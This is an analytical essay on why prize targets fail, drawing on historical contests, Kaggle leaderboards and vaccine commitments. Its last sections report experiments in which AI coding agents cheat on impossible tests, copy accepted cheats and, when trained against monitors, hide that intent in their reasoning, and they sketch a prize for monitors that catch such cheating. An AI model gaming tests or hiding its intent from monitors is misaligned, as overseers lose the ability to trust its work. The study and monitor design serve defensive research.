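
| Case | Purpose | What the target measured | What it left out | What entrants did | Sponsor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude Act | Safer, faster voyages | Error on reaching the West Indies | Price, and whether others could copy the method | Harrison built one superb watch | Paid half, then demanded copies |
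| Feynman's motor | Unclear | Size of a working motor | Method of manufacture | McLellan built it by hand | Paid |
| ARPA speech programme | Computers that understand speech | Errors with a 1,000-word vocabulary | How freely words could combine | Harpy's team used a tight grammar | Stopped funding; later introduced common tests |
| DARPA vehicle races | Driverless military vehicles | Time over a desert course | Traffic, route-finding, cost | One team edited its route by hand | Paid, then added traffic |
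| Netflix Prize | Better recommendations | Error in predicted ratings | Complexity, viewing habits, privacy | Blended hundreds of models | Paid, but used only two models from an earlier round |
| Automotive X Prize | Efficient cars that people want | Miles per gallon equivalent | Comfort and appeal | Built very light cars | Paid |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Warning of future failures | Scores that fall as models grow | Whether the trend would last | Found trends that often reversed | Withheld the larger prizes |
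| ELK prize | AI that reports what it knows | Survival of known counterexamples | Counterexamples nobody had thought of | Sent 197 proposals | Paid many small prizes |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Safer software | Planted flaws found and repaired | Ease of installation | Built systems that outsiders could not run | Added prizes for deployment |
| ARC Prize | Progress towards AGI | Score on hidden puzzles | Earlier practice | Fitted large models onto cheap hardware | Issued harder versions |
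| OpenAI's research intern | Faster research | Nothing agreed in advance | A pass mark | OpenAI judged its own system | Announced success |
| Navier-Stokes prize | Understanding | Proof of one of four statements | Whether people can follow the proof | OpenAI's agents used an external force | Must wait until at least 2028 |
| Korean model contest | A model Korea controls | Points from tests and judges | A definition of "independent" | Naver borrowed encoders | Eliminated Naver, then planned a moving target |

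As far as the record shows, no sponsor in the table clearly paid a prize for gaming. Narrow solutions were much more common, and most came from people who had read the rules carefully and followed them.

### Five causes of failure

The most common cause is that the sponsor did not measure something it cared about. This happened in the speech programme, the car contest and the AI Cyber Challenge.

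In other challenges, the test did not represent the real problem well. Image classifiers that resisted tiny changes to pixels were not much safer from real attackers, and old DVD ratings became a poor guide to what people would stream.

A target that depends on somebody else's progress becomes less useful when that progress moves the baseline. Korea's 95 per cent target is the obvious example. The ARC Prize's $700,000 offer is a milder one, because a commercial model reached a perfect score before any eligible entrant did.

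Undefined terms caused the most bitter disputes. Harrison and Naver both learned what a phrase meant only after they had done the work. Entrants tend to bear the loss when a sponsor leaves a term undefined, whereas a sponsor that omits a variable from the target usually ends up paying for something it can't use.

The last cause is that the target leaves out a cost or harm. Netflix's contest risked the privacy of subscribers who had not entered, and the longitude threshold did not include the cost of a watch.

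Some cases don't fit this pattern. The Navier-Stokes target was exact, and its author deliberately allowed the external force that disappointed some specialists. Feynman never recorded a purpose for his motor prize, so we can't say whether the target missed it. Nobody knew how to recognise a correct answer to the ELK prize, which was a deeper problem than its wording. The bird-or-bicycle contest seems never to have got past its warm-up.

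Famous cases are also a poor sample of prizes in general.

### A century of farm machinery

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies a larger and much less famous set of contests. From 1839 to 1939, the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered prizes at its annual show for ploughs, reapers, steam engines and other equipment, and it usually published the list of prizes a year ahead. In that time, 15,032 inventions competed and the judges made 1,986 awards.

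The researchers sorted these inventions, and British patents for similar ones, into 12 categories. They then checked whether a category had more patents in years when the Society offered prizes in it. The Society might have chosen fields in which invention was already speeding up, but between 1856 and 1872 it rotated the prizes on a fixed three-year cycle, so their timing was unlikely to follow inventors' activity.

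In those years, each extra medal on offer was associated with 8 per cent more patents in its category and 18 per cent more patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, which suggests that the inventions were worth something. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase in patents of less than 1 per cent. But the effect of medals on renewed patents weakened when the researchers controlled for prize money, and over the whole century they found no effect on patents that they could distinguish from chance.

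The researchers also asked whether prizes created new work or only moved inventors between types of machine. Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered more than once and 95 of those switched category, but prizes had no detectable effect on whether they switched. Patenting also rose among inventors who never entered. The 2011 version concludes that redirected effort cannot explain the increase. *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012) is more cautious and says that redirected effort explains the increase "only" in part. The researchers acknowledge that some inventors may also have held back an idea until their category's turn came.

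The evidence that prizes steer invention is fairly good for one 17-year period and weak outside it. The study does not measure whether the machines were useful to farmers, but the Society designed its trials to find that out, testing reapers on working farms at harvest time. In 1877 its judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough, and the next year they awarded it to an improved machine.

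### Leaderboards in 120 contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examines whether entrants tuned their programs to the public leaderboard in 120 Kaggle contests. During a contest, Kaggle shows scores on only one part of its hidden data, as Netflix did. If entrants had tuned their programs to that part, their scores would have dropped on the other.

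The researchers found little sign of this, even among the top tenth of submissions. In 34 contests scored by the percentage of correct answers, the average gap between public and final scores was mostly within two percentage points in either direction. The five exceptions had small test sets or a split that was not random. In one, the final score depended on only 100 items. Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, found a correlation of 0.99 between public and final scores across 57 Kaggle contests.

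Suppose an entrant submits many different programs, each of which would get 80 per cent right in the long run, and keeps the one with the best public score. On average, luck alone would raise that score above 80 per cent, and by more if the test is small.

| Programs submitted | 100 public items | 10,000 public items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points | 1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 14 points | 1.5 points |

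Allowing a hundred times as many attempts increases the contribution of luck to a score by only half, while using a hundred times as many test items reduces it by about nine-tenths. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. An entrant who deliberately uses the scores to work out the hidden answers could gain more than luck would provide.

This is good evidence that not every contest is gamed. But both parts of the hidden data normally come from the same source, so comparing them can't reveal an omitted variable or an unrepresentative test, and the Netflix Prize would easily have passed this comparison.

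### What rounds and judges cost

A hidden test is expensive because somebody has to write it, keep it secret and replace it once entrants have learned too much about it. A sponsor that revises its target in rounds pays for this each time, but may offset some of the cost by awarding part of the prize before the end. Lemus and Marshall modelled the 57 Kaggle contests to estimate the effect of such early payments. They estimated that, on average, a well-chosen scheme would match the best score achieved with a single final prize while using 52 per cent of the budget.

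In their experiment with student teams at two universities, results improved when 30 per cent of the money went to the first team to pass a set score and the rest to the final leader. Early payments improve performance on whatever the contest measures, so they don't help if the measure is wrong. But they give the sponsor a natural date to review the entries and reconsider the measure for the next round.

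Judgement clauses are easy to write, but they create uncertainty for entrants. The agricultural judges used their discretion to withhold some advertised prizes and to give 498 silver medals when the Society had advertised only 205. They published a detailed report on the machines after each trial, whereas the Korean ministry published no such report from its expert reviewers. The trials cost about £2,000 a year by 1878, and expense was a major reason the Society later held fewer of them.

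### Paying by the dose

A sponsor can also pay only when people use the result. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to subsidise purchases of a product that meets a written standard. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the first large trial. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

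The standard was a target product profile, a list of the minimum features that a vaccine needed. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* required it to cover at least 60 per cent of the strains found in serious infections in the target region, including three named types. It also had to:

- keep for two years at 2 to 8°C
- need no more than three doses in a baby's first year, starting at six weeks or earlier
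- come in containers of one dose or a few doses.

A target based only on how well the vaccine worked would have omitted all three. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the profile.

A manufacturer earned nothing just for meeting the profile. Gavi, the international alliance that ran the scheme, gives an example in *How the pneumococcal AMC works*. A firm that promises 50 million doses a year for ten years would meet a quarter of the expected need, so it can earn a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. This is paid as a bonus of $3.50 a dose on top of a price of at most $3.50. The bonus runs out after 107 million doses, about a fifth of the 500 million promised, and the firm must supply the rest at the capped price.

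Tying the money to a promised quantity matters because, as Kremer and colleagues point out, a simple bonus per dose would let a firm with no competitors build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine reached nearly half of the children in the countries that Gavi supports. Kremer and colleagues found that its coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than that of a rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. That is encouraging, but these economists helped to design the scheme and compared it with only one other vaccine. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the scheme.

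The scheme's effect on research is less clear. The Médecins Sans Frontières Access Campaign (2020), run by the medical charity, lists faster research as the first of the scheme's four objectives. But suitable vaccines were already in late trials when donors made their pledges, and Kudymowa and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet tested this kind of commitment as a way to encourage research. Gavi's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically* (2020) nevertheless quotes a Gavi manager as saying that the scheme had "achieved everything it set out to do". A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, had just agreed to supply a vaccine at $2 a dose. The institute had also received direct funding for development.

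Payment by use has its own weaknesses. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms may lobby for a specification that suits their product and excludes a rival's. Challenge Works summarises a model by the economists Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski in which inventors inflate their sales figures, for instance by buying their own products. If a sponsor can't check the figures, a patent may work better than a prize based on sales.

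### Cash, patents and buyers

Patents also tie an inventor's reward to use, which is why the model by Galasso and colleagues combines them with cash. With a patent alone, an inventor does too little work on the measured quality, because customers pay for only part of that quality's value to society. Patent races tend to favour speed over quality, which a cash reward for performance can correct. If the sponsor can describe the solution fully and only one quality matters, cash alone is enough.

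Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, found historical support for combining prizes with patents at the Royal Society of Arts in London. The society advertised nearly 6,000 prizes between 1754 and 1782 but paid only about a third of them. It would not reward patented inventions, so people with a valuable idea usually patented it and ignored the prizes. The society eventually considered its efforts "futile". The agricultural society, by contrast, let entrants win prizes for inventions they had patented.

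A patent lets its owner charge high prices. To avoid this, Michael Kremer, one of the economists who later worked on the vaccine scheme, proposed in 1998 that governments buy patents and make them free to use. Rival firms would bid for the patent in an auction, and the government would pay the inventor more than the winning bid, for example double, to reflect the invention's wider benefit to society. In a few cases, chosen at random, the top bidder would have to buy the patent, which would give all bidders a reason to bid what they thought it was worth.

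All these schemes rely on buyers to notice what the sponsor left out. That works for a vaccine that spoils in the heat, but less well for AI safety, where the people at risk may not be customers. A company choosing between two AI systems has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from harm.

### When the entrants are AI agents

People usually need time to find a weakness in a target, and many would be embarrassed to use it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents, counting an agent again in each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent that wrote such code to pass the faulty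 test was therefore cheating, not merely gaming the target.

These results come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model. In some of them, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
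| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents cheated even without an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents who saw an empty file and were not told this. Most contest rules contain a similar statement, because they have to explain how to win.

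Cheating could also carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first file had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

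The choice of model matters a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. None of the experiments was a real contest, either. All the tasks were programming problems with an impossible test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

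Even so, a contest with a public leaderboard and published code closely resembles Vaid's shared file. Openness is one of the best features of the Netflix and ARC prizes, since it lets entrants learn from each other. If the entrants are agents, one accepted cheat could spread through the field before an organiser notices, and the method would stay public even after the cheat was disqualified. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82 per cent copied a marked one.

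An organiser who follows this advice has to check entries before posting their scores, so honest entrants wait longer for feedback.

### Redrafting a target

Suppose a sponsor wants to deal with this problem and offers $1 million for the first monitor that catches 95 per cent of cheating by AI coding agents.

"Cheating" is undefined. The sponsor could borrow Vaid's definition, which covers code that names particular test inputs, adjusts a value to satisfy a test against the rules, or alters the test file. Entrants would then know what to look for, but the sponsor may have to pay for a monitor that misses every kind of cheating not on the list.

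The draft also omits false alarms, so a monitor that flags everything would win. If 700 of 10,000 pieces of work are cheats, the rate among Vaid's lone agents, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of them finds 665. If it also flags 10 per cent of the honest work, it raises 930 false alarms, and most of its warnings are wrong. A limit of 1 per cent cuts the false alarms to 93, and 88 per cent of the warnings are then right. To enforce that limit, the sponsor needs thousands of examples that somebody has confirmed as honest. Confirming them is slow, and in Vaid's first experiment the automatic detector was right about only 78 per cent of the code it flagged.

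The sponsor should make the test representative by using hidden examples from agents working alone and in teams, on ordinary software as well as puzzles. It can plant impossible tests so that it knows where to look for cheating. This requires a new set of problems for each contest, and planted cases may still be easier to spot than natural ones.

The baseline will also change, because next year's agents may cheat in new ways. The sponsor can solve this by repeating the contest every year and naming the models for each round, but it then has to divide its $1 million or find more. It should also give all entrants the same model to build their monitors with, though this rule could exclude a better monitor built on something else.

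A monitor might cost more to run than the agent it watches, so the sponsor needs a spending limit, which rules out some thorough but expensive methods. A more serious danger is that developers will train agents against the monitor. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) in which agents trained this way kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. The sponsor could train an agent against each finalist's monitor and then repeat the test, though this would probably be the most expensive revision.

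The new target might read:

> Each year, we will award $200,000 for the monitor that catches the most cheating, as the rules define it, in hidden work by five named AI models. The monitor must catch at least 95 per cent of the cheating, flag at most 1 per cent of honest work, add at most a tenth to computing costs, and pass again after we train an agent to evade it. All entrants must build on the model we supply. We will pay another $100,000 if developers with no connection to the winner are still using the monitor a year later.

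The final payment rewards ease of use, which the other conditions don't measure, but it also favours companies that already have customers. Each added condition will put off some entrants, and perhaps no monitor can pass the second test. A sponsor with only $50,000 should probably keep the definition, the limit on false alarms and the hidden examples, and drop the rest.
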